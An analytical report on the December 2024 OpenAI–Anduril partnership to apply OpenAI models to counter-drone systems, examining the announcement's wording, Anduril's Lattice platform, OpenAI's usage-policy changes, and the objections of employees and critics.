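# The OpenAI–Anduril counter-drone partnership of December 2024: what was announced and on what terms

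## Counter-drone defence, Anduril's Lattice and OpenAI's military rules before the deal

On 4 December 2024 the defence company Anduril Industries and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a partnership to use OpenAI's models in systems that protect US and allied forces from drones. The companies released a statement, which ASDNews reprinted as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), but did not publish the contract. People disagree about the terms mainly because Anduril builds weapons and OpenAI's rules at the time barred anyone from using its technology to harm people or develop weapons.

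### Counter-drone defence, step by step

On 28 January 2024 a drone struck a US base in Jordan, killing three service members and injuring more than 40; Pentagon officials blamed Iran-backed militias, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025). The equipment for dealing with such attacks is called counter-unmanned aircraft systems, or CUAS, and includes the sensors and software that find and identify a drone and the jammers and weapons that stop it.

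The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for front-line units, lists four active steps: detect, identify, decide and, if necessary, engage. A later Pentagon guide puts tracking alongside identification and ends with a report up the chain of command, according to Nieberg's *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide* (2026). This section treats tracking as a separate step because it is a large part of what Anduril's software does.

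Detection means that a sensor registers something in the air. Radar measures an object's range, direction and speed. Radio-frequency receivers scan for signals between a drone and its pilot, acoustic sensors pick up the sound of motors and propellers, and ordinary and infrared cameras provide images. Tracking combines successive detections into one moving object with a position and a heading. Identification means determining whether the object is a drone or a bird, whose it is and, if possible, what it is carrying.

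Then someone, often an operator, decides what to do about it. The operator is the service member who watches the sensor picture and chooses a response or helps a commander choose one. The rules of engagement limit the options.

Counter-drone systems use broadly two methods, jamming and interception. A jammer disrupts either the drone's radio link to its pilot, which can make it land or fly back, or its navigation signal. Interception stops the drone physically, with nets, gunfire, lasers or another drone, for example. Neither method is reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at the systems that US agencies were using at home. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2022) found that few could jam or disable a drone successfully, and that many of those worked only within about 1,000 feet. A drone that can navigate by itself may also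 keep flying after it loses its link, and one that falls or explodes can injure people underneath.

Small drones are hard to detect. The Pentagon sorts drones into five groups by weight, speed and altitude, and the U.S. Army counts the two lightest, up to 55 pounds, as small. Conventional air defences can deal with the larger classes but have difficulty tracking and identifying the small ones, which reflect little radar energy and make little noise. A skilled pilot can make detection harder by flying low behind trees and buildings, approaching from the direction of the sun, or sending several drones at once. The pilot can also program the route in advance and switch off the control link in flight, which leaves no control signal for a radio receiver to find. Detection systems can also raise false alarms, and GAO lists birds, power lines and LED lights among the things that confuse them.

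Defenders combine sensors because each type has different weaknesses. Radar covers a wide area at night and in bad weather, but it may not show what a small object is. A camera can show that if it is pointed in the right direction. *Drone Surveillance with Radar* gives the example of a radar that cues a high-resolution camera to confirm the target. Cranny-Evans (2024), in *Counter drone innovation*, writes that a spectrum analyser, which is a radio sensor, may show that a drone is present without showing which type. Adding cameras and radar gives the defender enough information to shoot it down or jam it, as appropriate.

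All of this has to happen quickly. Small commercial drones typically fly at 20 to 45 miles per hour, according to a 2026 Pentagon handbook covered in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. At the top of that range, a drone detected a mile away arrives in 80 seconds. Most of that time is spent comparing feeds, ruling out false alarms and identifying the object, which software might speed up. The handbook describes AI as useful for sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies, and large language models as useful for summarising fast-moving information. It leaves the decision to engage to people. The guidance came eighteen months after the deal, so it isn't evidence of what Anduril and OpenAI had agreed, but it does show that a language model can be used in drone defence without aiming anything.

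### Anduril and Lattice

Anduril, founded in 2017 and based in Costa Mesa, California, sold equipment for each of these steps. Its Long-Range Sentry Towers carry radio-frequency and optical sensors, and its Pulsar devices jam drones. Its interceptors were Anvil, a four-rotor drone that crashes into its target, and Roadrunner-M, which TurDef's *Anduril Announces Partnership with OpenAI* classes as a loitering munition, an armed drone that can wait in the air before it strikes. The company was also developing cruise missiles and an uncrewed combat aircraft.

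Anduril was a well-established supplier by the time of the announcement. Courtney Albon of the trade publication C4ISRNET reported a $250 million contract for 500 Roadrunners from a Defense Department customer that Anduril did not name. The company also had a $200 million counter-drone contract with the Marine Corps, and investors valued it at $14 billion, according to TechYes' *Openai anduril partnership counterdrone systems* (2024), which credits the contract figure to the *Wall Street Journal*. Anduril was also a supplier to Replicator, a Pentagon programme for buying new technology faster than the usual process allows. Replicator's first round aimed to field thousands of small drones. In September 2024 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, announced that the second would focus on defending against small drones.

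Lattice is software that connects equipment made by Anduril and other companies. Oracle (2024), which agreed that September to host Lattice on its cloud, called it a platform for command and control, the military term for directing forces and equipment. In its documentation from December 2024, Anduril calls the software's basic unit an "entity", a data record for anything a user might need to refer to or command. A drone, a stray radio signal or a zone drawn on a map can each be an entity. Entities include "tracks", which are contacts the user does not control, and "assets", which include the user's own equipment. Together, the entities make up a common operational picture, a shared and constantly updated view of the area. This is meant to improve an operator's situational awareness, or knowledge of what is nearby, what it is doing and what it may do next.

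The response to a drone attack would run roughly as follows. A tower's radar detects an object, and Lattice creates a track for it. A camera turns towards the object and its data goes into the same track, so the operator sees one object instead of two. If the camera shows a drone, the track's description changes to match. The operator then picks a response, and Lattice passes the order to a jammer or an interceptor.

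The last step depends on what Anduril calls tasking, which *The Lattice API*, its guide for programmers, describes as sending a sequence of commands to machines connected to the platform. Anduril's *Building with Lattice* explains that outside developers' programs can also push data into Lattice, pull data out (the tracks from a tower, for instance), or both. A program that summarises tracks for an operator has a far smaller role than one that sends tasks to an interceptor, and Lattice supports both, so knowing that a company's model works with Lattice reveals little about what the model does.

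Anduril could bring AI into drone defence without OpenAI. Its first Sentry towers already ran computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) and sensor fusion (the merging of data from several sensors). According to Anduril's *Principles*, they did this on the tower itself and sorted suspected threats without a human operator. Engineers call running a model on equipment in the field, rather than in a remote data centre, edge deployment. OpenAI's large models, by contrast, worked mainly with language and general images and ran in data centres.

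Lattice Mesh, the networking part of the platform, moves data between sensors, vehicles, weapons and command posts. Many military networks send everything through a central hub or cloud service and work poorly when an enemy jams the connection. In a mesh, which has no single centre, each piece of equipment can publish data and subscribe to data from others. The software looks for a working path between them and prioritises the most important traffic.

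On Tuesday 3 December 2024, the day before the OpenAI announcement, the Pentagon announced a $100 million agreement between its Chief Digital and AI Office and Anduril to expand the mesh. Any US military service or combatant command may use the agreement. Reports call it a three-year deal, but DefenseScoop's *Anduril wins $100M deal from CDAO to scale ‘edge data mesh’ capabilities* also gives an estimated completion date of November 2028, nearly four years after the award. GovConWire reported that the Pentagon committed about $33 million of the money at the outset.

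In its own release on the award, which appeared as ASDNews' *CDAO Awards Anduril Production Agreement to Deliver Edge Data Mesh* (2024), Anduril wrote that partners could connect to the mesh and use its data, "to include partner-developed, generative AI capabilities at the edge". Anduril was therefore already offering the Pentagon a network into which another company's generative model could fit. The release does not name OpenAI or tie the $100 million to the partnership, so the timing may be a coincidence. Anduril also described the mesh as a way to connect sensors to weapons for air defence, long-range fires and "time-sensitive targeting". Drone defence was one of several uses for the software, some of which were offensive.

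### OpenAI's rules on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm. The examples included "weapons development" and, separately, "military and warfare". That wording seemed to rule out almost any work for the Pentagon. It is less clear how firmly OpenAI would have enforced the ban, since in 2023 the company would not tell reporters whether it would.

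On 10 January OpenAI rewrote the page and removed the words "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* revealed that week. The page still banned using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI had not announced the change, and described the rewrite as an effort to make the rules clearer and more readable.

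The new rule prohibited certain acts by any user instead of a whole field of activity, so a military could now be a customer if it did not use the models for those acts. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, at first declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. He later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller version of this explanation quoted by Army Technology, a spokesperson said it had been unclear whether the old word "military" allowed such projects.

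That is a reasonable argument for an exception, but it does not explain why OpenAI removed the whole phrase instead of carving out cybersecurity, and critics noticed. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about the risks of military use with OpenAI researchers in 2022, told The Intercept that the emphasis had moved from safety to compliance with the law, and that the law permits a good deal of weapons work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, foresaw something close to the Anduril deal. She thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military infrastructure as long as nobody counted that as developing weapons. She also thought it would be disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command-and-control systems around it, a category that includes Lattice.

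The January 2024 wording was still in force when the partnership began. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists no changes between 10 January 2024 and 29 January 2025, almost two months after the announcement.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was looking for government business. It began working with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy quickly from private companies, and in August 2024 its GPT-4 became part of a Microsoft and Palantir offering for classified defence and intelligence networks, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*.

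On 24 October, the day the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) wrote in a post that its policies prohibited using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". The rule itself was slightly broader, as it covered using weapons as well as developing them. Both the rule and the summary cover the destruction of property, which matters for a system whose purpose may be to destroy somebody's drone. OpenAI also said its Product Policy and National Security teams would check each proposed use against the policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. The post did not explain how the teams would settle conflicts between these values, or whether anyone outside the company would see the result.

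The examples in the post were mild. OpenAI was already helping DARPA with network defence and the US Agency for International Development with paperwork, and it had a bioscience research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Possible future work included logistics, translation, summarising documents, and studying how to reduce civilian harm. The post did not list air defence, the subject of the Anduril announcement six weeks later.

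OpenAI's competitors were also moving into military work. In November 2024, Anthropic arranged with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to sell its models to US defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta opened its Llama models to military work that it had previously prohibited. *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) traces this shift.

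## What the announcement says

Anduril published the announcement on its website on 4 December 2024 and promoted the partnership on X with the words "America needs to win", according to The Washington Times (2024). The reprints in ASDNews and in Soldier Systems' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance U.S. Artificial Intelligence Leadership* have the same six paragraphs, so the wording is not in real doubt.

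The announcement is a press release, and most of it gives the companies' aims and their reasons for the deal. Only a few sentences are commitments to do something specific.

### Drones and other threats

The announcement opens with a broad aim, to "develop and responsibly deploy" AI for "national security missions", which could cover almost anything a military or an intelligence agency does. In the next sentence, the companies give a much narrower aim. They hoped to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's equipment and software to improve the systems that protect US and allied military personnel from "unmanned drones and other aerial devices". They did not define the other devices, which might be anything from balloons to missiles.

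The second paragraph begins by citing the danger from "both emerging unmanned systems and legacy manned platforms" as justification for the partnership. Legacy manned platforms, which are older aircraft with people on board, matter here because shooting one down will probably kill someone, and OpenAI's usage policies barred using the service to harm people.

The companies probably mention crewed aircraft only as background. They include them in the threat, but write that the partnership "will focus on" counter-unmanned aircraft systems, which exist to deal with drones. That focus doesn't rule out other targets, and the same sentence refers to "potentially lethal aerial threats" without restricting these to drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) describes an "initial focus" on anti-drone systems. The companies don't use the word "initial", but it is a fair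 inference from the announcement's broad opening sentence.

### "Explore" and "trained on"

The companies "will explore" how AI models could "rapidly synthesize time-sensitive data", reduce operators' workload and improve situational awareness. Synthesizing data presumably means combining, say, a radar track, a camera image and a radio signal into one account that an operator can use. Reducing the workload might mean fewer screens to watch or fewer reports to write.

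"Explore" commits the companies to very little. They could run some tests, decide that the models were no use for counter-drone work, and still have done everything they promised. The opening sentence mentions deployment but gives no product or date. The announcement names two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, but only to explain who OpenAI is, and it does not identify the models that the partnership would use.

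The companies wanted to improve the defence systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond" to threats, and responding includes jamming a drone or shooting it down. But the three uses they planned to explore for OpenAI's models all concern information. The natural reading is that the models would help people assess a threat and other parts of the system would deal with it. But the companies did not say this, and they did not rule out a model that recommends a response or passes an order to a weapon.

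Even on the natural reading, the models would contribute to the response, because an operator who identifies a drone sooner can shoot it down sooner. Lucy Suchman had objected to something similar in January, when she doubted that anyone could honestly separate a weapon from the command system around it.

The announcement's firmest statement is that the models "will be trained on" Anduril's "library of data on CUAS threats and operations", with no qualifier such as "explore" or "aim". This promise is slightly odd, since the companies were only going to explore uses for these same models.

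The sentence also leaves out who would do the training, and news reports differ on this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) describes OpenAI as training its own software on Anduril's data. The Washington Times refers to models that the two companies develop. An MIT Technology Review article, *We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril’s vision* (2024), describes Anduril as building models in partnership with OpenAI.

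Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, later told David George of the venture capital firm a16z that "we don't do AI model research" and that Anduril takes the best technology others have built (*How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril*; George and Schimpf, 2025). This favours Bloomberg's version but doesn't settle the matter, because a company can adapt somebody else's model without doing research of its own.

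The companies probably had fine-tuning in mind, the usual way to adapt a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Counter-drone records alone would be far too narrow to train a general language model from scratch. A fine-tuning example might pair a set of sensor readings with a correct description of the object that produced them.

The announcement leaves open whether OpenAI's staff did this work or Anduril did it through OpenAI's ordinary tools. If OpenAI's staff did it, the company was making a specialised military model and handling Anduril's data. Otherwise, its role was closer to what it does for any business customer.

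The companies also did not describe what was in Anduril's library. On 6 December, two days after the announcement, Anduril and Palantir presented a separate plan to gather data from Lattice, including highly classified data, for training AI models. The MIT Technology Review reporter predicted that this larger collection would greatly help the work with OpenAI, but the OpenAI announcement mentions only Anduril's own library.

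### Competition with China

The third paragraph is almost entirely a justification for the partnership. The companies describe an "accelerating race" between the United States and China to lead in AI, and warn that if the US "cedes ground" it may lose the technological edge that supports its security. They add that adversaries without a commitment to freedom and democracy might then use AI to threaten other countries.

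This argument has little to do with drone defence, since it would support selling the Pentagon almost any AI product. The attacks that made drones an urgent problem for US forces also came from elsewhere. Albon (2024), in *Anduril, OpenAI join to boost counter-drone tech for US bases, troops*, connects the deal with weaponised drones in the Middle East and Ukraine. She cites a Defense Intelligence Agency report that attacks by Iran-backed groups in the Red Sea had affected 65 countries.

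The companies' widest aim in the announcement is for the Department of Defense and the "Intelligence Community", the US spy agencies, to have access to the most advanced, effective and safe AI in the world. Including the spy agencies, whose main business is not air defence, suggests that the companies saw drone defence as a beginning, though the statement is not a contract to supply those agencies.

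### Schimpf, Altman and the promise of oversight

The announcement then quotes both chief executives, and Schimpf's statement is the more specific. He expected the partnership to let Anduril use OpenAI's "world-class expertise" to address "urgent Air Defense capability gaps across the world". Air defence covers missiles and crewed aircraft as well as drones. "Expertise" suggests that OpenAI would provide advice or engineers as well as models, but Schimpf did not elaborate.

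Schimpf also described both companies as "committed to developing responsible solutions" that help "military and intelligence operators" make "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". This is an aim rather than a commitment, and he gave no measure of speed or accuracy. The two can conflict. An operator who waits for a clearer camera image will make fewer mistakes but have less time to act.

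In his statement, operators make the decisions. This is the clearest sign in the announcement that people would stay in charge, but it is not a rule that a person must approve each use of force.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company's AI was meant to benefit "as many people as possible" and that the company backed American efforts to keep the technology in line with "democratic values". He said the partnership would help ensure that OpenAI's technology "protects U.S. military personnel", and would help the national security community "understand and responsibly use" AI to keep citizens safe and free. He did not mention drones or air defence.

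Altman's statement commits OpenAI to little, if anything, specific. Helping officials understand AI might involve training courses or technical advice, but he promised neither. He also stated no limits, and the announcement doesn't mention OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibited developing weapons. The company described its limits to reporters separately.

The last paragraph appears to make a commitment. "Subject to robust oversight," the companies write, the collaboration "will be guided by technically-informed protocols emphasizing trust and accountability". The protocols would apply to the "employment" of AI as well as its development, so in principle they would cover what soldiers do with the finished system. This could be important because a developer's influence often ends when the customer takes delivery.

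The announcement mentions protocols and oversight, but the companies did not publish the protocols or name an overseer. In October 2024, OpenAI had described a review of national security projects by two of its own teams. The oversight could be that review, the Pentagon's normal supervision of its suppliers, or something new.

### The link to Lattice

The announcement mentions Lattice once, where it states that the companies would combine OpenAI's models with Lattice and "Anduril's high-performance defense systems", a phrase broad enough to include sensor towers, jammers and interceptors. The companies did not explain how these would connect. Lattice accepts both programs that only read data and programs that send tasks, so it is unclear which role OpenAI's models would have.

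An Anduril spokesperson gave more detail in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*. The spokesperson described adding OpenAI's tools to the Lattice mesh network to help turn large amounts of data into information that operators and analysts could use. This would help them "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately" and make better decisions from a safer position. The article also suggests that the deal might be connected to the Pentagon's new $100 million mesh contract.

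Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Strikes Deal With Military Contractor to Provide AI for Attack Drones*, repeats that quotation from *WIRED* but attributes it to a former OpenAI employee who wanted to remain anonymous. Two people are unlikely to have come up with such a long and polished sentence independently. It reads like prepared company text, so Anduril's spokesperson is the more likely source, though a former employee might have passed on wording from OpenAI. The attribution matters because an anonymous insider who confirmed the models' role would be a second witness, while Anduril's press office would only be repeating the company's own description.

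An Anduril spokesperson also told MIT Technology Review that the mesh was not "making recommendations for battlefield decisions" and only brought "time-sensitive information" to operators. This fits the three uses in the announcement well and shares some of the announcement's wording. The apparent limit applies to the mesh, which moves data around, and a model connected to the mesh could still make recommendations.

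Anduril had already been considering language models for its own drones. In September 2024 it showed reporters four jet-powered drones in west Texas, which one person directed by voice and keyboard. When a simulated enemy aircraft approached, the software prompted the operator for permission to engage. The operator named a drone and told it to attack, and the drone fired a simulated missile, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril unveils new cruise-missile like weapon, plus voice-controlled drones* (2024).

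This need not have been a language model taking orders, though it sounds like one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* explains that planners had already set the patrol area, the formations and the requirement to ask permission. The operator then triggered these prepared behaviours with brevity codes, the short standard phrases of military radio. Speech recognition and a fixed list of commands could do most of that.

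Separately, Kevin Chlan, a senior director at Anduril, told Breaking Defense that the company was exploring language models for drone operations, such as letting an operator ask a drone for a report after a long patrol. Anduril had tried this in simulation and hoped to try it in the air soon. Chlan did not identify the models.

Writing a report after a patrol is an information task, like the three uses in the OpenAI announcement. The tests make the modest reading of the deal more plausible, because Anduril already wanted a language model for that kind of job. But the company was also working on spoken commands for armed drones at the time, so the modest job was close to a larger one. Chlan told reporters that Anduril could build a kind of dial into its software to raise or lower the degree of autonomy as Pentagon policy changed.

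The details of the Lattice link have become more important since then. A Pentagon task force has chosen Lattice as a key command system for drone defence, under an $87 million contract. *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at least 20 suppliers had to feed their sensor and targeting data into Lattice at a US Northern Command exercise in September 2026. A model built into Lattice could thus reach equipment from many companies besides Anduril. The article does not mention OpenAI, so it is not evidence of what became of the partnership.

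### An illustration: 100 seconds

Suppose a radar picks up a drone 3 kilometres from a base, flying straight towards it at 30 metres a second (about 67 miles per hour), which is faster than most small commercial drones. The defenders have 3,000 ÷ 30 = 100 seconds before it arrives.

Schimpf told George that such a defence often takes three people, because the radar, the camera and the weapon are separate systems. MIT Technology Review describes one soldier turning a camera by hand, then using a basic messaging app to contact another soldier, who operates the weapon. The times below are invented to illustrate how long each step might take.

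| Step | Separate systems | Shared picture and AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the radar contact | 10 s | 10 s |
| Point a camera at the object | 20 s | 5 s |
| Work out what it is and whose | 20 s | 10 s |
| Tell the weapon's operator | 15 s | 0 s |
| Choose and approve a response | 15 s | 10 s |
| Time left | 20 s (drone at 600 m) | 65 s (drone at 1,950 m) |

Synthesizing data would save time mostly in the third row, where someone has to compare the radar track with the camera image and any radio signal. Reducing the burden on operators would help in the second and fourth rows, because one person could do the work of three. Situational awareness matters most in the fifth row, because an operator who already knows that no friendly drones are flying nearby and that a second drone is following the first has fewer questions to ask before choosing a response.

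But much of this saving would not need OpenAI. In late November, before the deal was public, Anduril showed the MIT Technology Review reporter a similar scenario on Lattice. A sensor tower spotted a truck, and Lattice gave the operator the option to send a surveillance drone. When someone in the truck launched a drone, Lattice marked that as a threat too and gave the option to send an interceptor. One person could have run the whole defence with a few mouse clicks. The article mentions no OpenAI model in the demonstration.

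A language model would help more when the useful information is in words. A neighbouring unit might have sent a message saying the drone is theirs, or yesterday's incident report might describe one that took the same route. Radar software can't make much use of either. But the model has to be quick, because if a summary takes five seconds to arrive, the drone will have flown another 150 metres. The summary also has to be right, or the operator will lose time checking it. Defense One noted that some researchers had warned about the accuracy of consumer language models in military settings.

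Better sensors might help more. Becky Farmer, a Northern Command spokesperson, told Vincent that seeing a drone farther out was "key to this fight". In this example, one more kilometre of radar range would add 33 seconds. The weapon's range also matters. Many of the working systems in GAO's review were effective only within about 1,000 feet, which this drone covers in ten seconds. In either column, an operator with such a system has ten seconds to use it, and the time saved earlier only helps the operator get ready.

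In this example, the announcement covers gathering and presenting information. It does not say whether OpenAI's models could also suggest a response, or what happens after the operator approves one. In January 2025, Schimpf told George that counter-drone systems needed to offer "viable options" and "intelligent suggestions", and then carry out the response automatically. When George asked whether this was a big part of the partnership with OpenAI, Schimpf said yes. He was speaking to an investor in his company and did not specify which of these tasks OpenAI's models would do, but suggesting a response and carrying it out both go beyond the three uses the announcement describes.

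## What the companies told reporters and staff, and what critics answered

The announcement sets no explicit limit on how Anduril could use OpenAI's models. OpenAI described several limits to reporters and its own staff, and much of the argument about the deal is about how much those limits mean.

### The limits OpenAI gave to reporters

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the technology it developed with Anduril would be used only for defense, according to The Independent's *OpenAI announces weapons company partnership to provide AI tech to military*. A spokesperson for OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that the partnership was consistent with company policy and "does not involve leveraging our technology to develop systems designed to harm others", a statement Al-Sibai quotes in her critical article.

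These assurances differ in scope, since "defensive applications" concerns how people use the technology and "designed to harm others" concerns what the companies build. A jammer isn't designed to harm anyone, but a unit could take one along on an attack. OpenAI would then have kept its assurance to MIT Technology Review but arguably broken the one it gave the Journal.

OpenAI's spokespeople also described the work as narrowly focused on drone threats to US personnel and facilities. In the announcement, the companies also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats and promised to protect allied forces. The spokespeople may have left out allies for brevity, but the omission of crewed aircraft matters more because they have people on board.

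The spokespeople added that OpenAI's policy team had vetted the project, which fits the review process OpenAI had described in October 2024. The vetting is only weak evidence that the deal complied with OpenAI's rules, because the company was judging its own deal by its own rules. OpenAI also did not publish the team's reasoning or any conditions it set.

OpenAI also reportedly ruled out the use of its models in Anduril's other weapons, but this is harder to confirm. The Independent's summary of the Journal statement includes the promise about defensive applications but lists no excluded products, and the sentence given to MIT Technology Review lists none either. The report may simply be an inference from "defensive only". If so, the inference is fair for Anduril's cruise missiles, which have no obvious role in protecting a base from drones. But a promise about Anduril's *other* weapons would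 not cover the Anvil and Roadrunner-M interceptors, because they are counter-drone equipment as well as weapons.

The OpenAI spokesperson's statement is good evidence of the position the company was willing to defend in public, and OpenAI would look bad if it proved false. But the statement isn't a contract term, and OpenAI could later agree to broader uses without telling anyone. The limits also came from OpenAI, and it is unclear whether Anduril accepted them. In Defense One's article, Anduril's spokesperson describes what the tools would do for operators and mentions no restriction. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Defense One's questions.

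### What employees asked in December 2024

OpenAI employees began discussing the deal on internal forums the day it was announced. The Washington Post reviewed some of their messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarises the Post's findings. Employees asked for more transparency. Some doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to countering drone attacks, and asked how it would prevent use against piloted aircraft or for other military purposes. One accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about the company's reputation. Some supported the partnership.

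The question about piloted aircraft was a good one, because a counter-drone system has to recognise crewed aircraft, if only so that the operator can leave them alone. A model that can describe a drone's track can probably describe a helicopter's too, so training on drone data wouldn't be enough to prevent the technology's use against other targets. That would take another safeguard, such as a contract clause, a block in the software, or a log of each use that someone reviews.

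OpenAI's executives quickly replied that the collaboration was solely about defensive systems. Employees had asked how OpenAI would keep it that way, but The Decoder's summary mentions no mechanism. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which concerns its separate 2026 contract with the Pentagon, OpenAI criticised other AI labs for relying mainly on usage policies as safeguards, and listed cloud deployment, security-cleared OpenAI staff and contractual protections among its own. Its reported assurances about Anduril in December 2024 rested on a stated purpose, the usage policies and an internal review.

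The executives also argued that democratically elected governments needed access to advanced technology and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Altman said that OpenAI was "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives" for the country.

Some employees answered that the United States also supplies weapons to authoritarian allies. This reply has some force because the executives' case depended on who would get the technology, and the companies promised in the announcement to protect allied forces without saying which ones. An executive could have answered that an authoritarian ally with better drone defences is much less worrying than one with better missiles. That is plausible, but it relies on the kind of system OpenAI was helping to build instead of on democracy.

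The messages show what employees were asking at the time, in words not written for the press, and what managers told them. They don't show how many employees shared a given view, because a reporter sees only a selection. They also offer little evidence about the contract. Executives reassuring staff had the same reasons to present the deal favourably as spokespeople talking to reporters, so "defensive only" should be treated as a single company claim even when it appears in both places.

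### The report of an unclassified-only limit

In March 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told employees the Anduril work was narrow and covered only unclassified workloads (computing that uses no secret government information). The announcement does not include this limit.

If this is right, it is probably the most informative term to become public, because whether information is classified usually has a definite answer, while people can argue at length about whether a use is defensive.

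The limit would also restrict what the models could do. Anduril's data on commercial drones or its own test flights might well be unclassified, but live sensor data from a base in a war zone is more likely to be at least partly secret. A model without access to that data would be of little use to the operator during an attack. Under the limit, the partnership looks more like development and testing than deployment, which fits the announcement's promise to "explore".

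Even with only unclassified data, engineers could use a model to improve the software that guides an interceptor. The limit to unclassified data also applied to this project, not to all military use of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft and Palantir had been offering GPT-4 for classified networks since August 2024.

WIRED also reported that a few dozen employees joined an internal channel to discuss their concerns. Some thought the models were too unreliable for the battlefield, while others felt reassured by what the company had told them about the limits.

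A few dozen people is not many for a company of OpenAI's size, and some may have joined out of curiosity. Google's employees had far more effect in 2018, when they objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify people in drone videos. Google declined to continue the work the following year, according to The Independent. At OpenAI, the unease seems to have stayed mostly inside the company. Al-Sibai, citing earlier reporting by WIRED, writes that OpenAI's first moves towards Pentagon work in January 2024 had also put off employees without leading to outright protest.

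WIRED's article was mainly about a different matter, which Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* outlines. Unnamed sources told WIRED that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. Microsoft confirmed on the record that its Azure OpenAI service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's own terms, but a spokesperson would not say exactly when the Pentagon got access. This partial confirmation is some reason to trust WIRED's reporting in general, but it doesn't confirm the unclassified limit.

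The account is also second-hand, because it describes what OpenAI told its staff, not what the contract says. It appeared about fifteen months after the deal, within days of OpenAI's agreement to put its models on classified Pentagon systems. Gold, reporting for CNN, describes employees venting in public and in private about how their leaders had handled that agreement. Someone unhappy with the new contract might remember the old one more favorably than it deserved. Still, the account is probably accurate about what staff heard, because "unclassified only" is a specific detail that no one had an obvious reason to invent.

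### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised OpenAI's policy change in January 2024, rejects the idea that calling the partnership "defensive" settles the matter. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of large technology companies. From late 2020 to mid-2021 she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI while the company worked out how to assess the risks of its Codex coding tool, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*.

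Khlaaf argues that defensive weapons are still weapons, and that a military can position them offensively. Whether the system is defensive depends on the mission, which OpenAI does not choose. For example, a brigade could advance into enemy territory with jammers and interceptors on its trucks. The equipment would protect soldiers from drones, as it would at a base in Jordan, but it would also support an attack that might not be possible without it.

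The argument that defensive equipment also helps an army to attack would apply to helmets and field hospitals too, and hardly anyone would say that a company that makes helmets is in the weapons business. But this objection only covers equipment that isn't a weapon, which might include a radar and perhaps a jammer, but not Roadrunner-M, which is an armed drone. OpenAI's ban on developing or using weapons, as Quartz quotes it, had no exception for weapons that protect people.

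### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI held that protecting people from drones was consistent with its ban on harm. The best argument for this is that such a ban is meant to keep people safe, and it would make them less safe if it stopped OpenAI from helping to defend against drones. A system that stopped the drone in Jordan would have saved three lives and need not have hurt anyone, since nobody was on board.

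The structure of the rule also helps OpenAI's case. It lists developing or using weapons as an example of harming people, not as a separate prohibition. On that reading, the rule is aimed at weapons used against people and doesn't cover a device that only wrecks machines.

One difficulty with this reading is that the rule's ban on destroying property, taken literally, would have barred OpenAI from helping to shoot down any drone. Nobody can have intended that, so OpenAI most likely did not have air defence in mind when it wrote the rule. Another difficulty is that an interceptor can hurt people when it misses or when debris falls, although the drone it was meant to stop might have hurt more.

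OpenAI therefore has a good answer to criticism about harm, but a weaker one to criticism about weapons. Its spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the company was not helping to develop systems "designed to harm others", a phrase that arguably excludes even a drone built to ram other drones. The spokesperson did not deny that OpenAI was helping to develop weapons. In January a critic had told The Intercept (2024) that the new policy seemed to evade the question of warfighting "by focusing specifically on weapons". By December OpenAI was emphasizing harm instead, which is an even narrower focus.

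Al-Sibai goes further than Khlaaf and calls the deal a "glaring loophole" in the policy, because OpenAI would be fully involved in the business of warfare once Anduril integrated its technology. But OpenAI's rules had allowed military customers since January 2024, so taking part in warfare did not by itself break them. Her headline also says the AI was for "attack drones", which neither company announced.

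### Informing an operator or directing a weapon

How convincing OpenAI's answer is depends a good deal on what its models do. Suppose a model only writes the operator a note saying that the object is probably a small quadcopter and that no friendly flights are due, and the operator then launches an interceptor. In that case, OpenAI can fairly say that its model neither developed nor used a weapon.

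Suppose the model picks the interceptor and prepares the order in Lattice, and the operator clicks to approve it. The model is then part of how the weapon works. A ban on using weapons would seem to apply, even if the mission is defensive, unless the ban covers only weapons meant for people.

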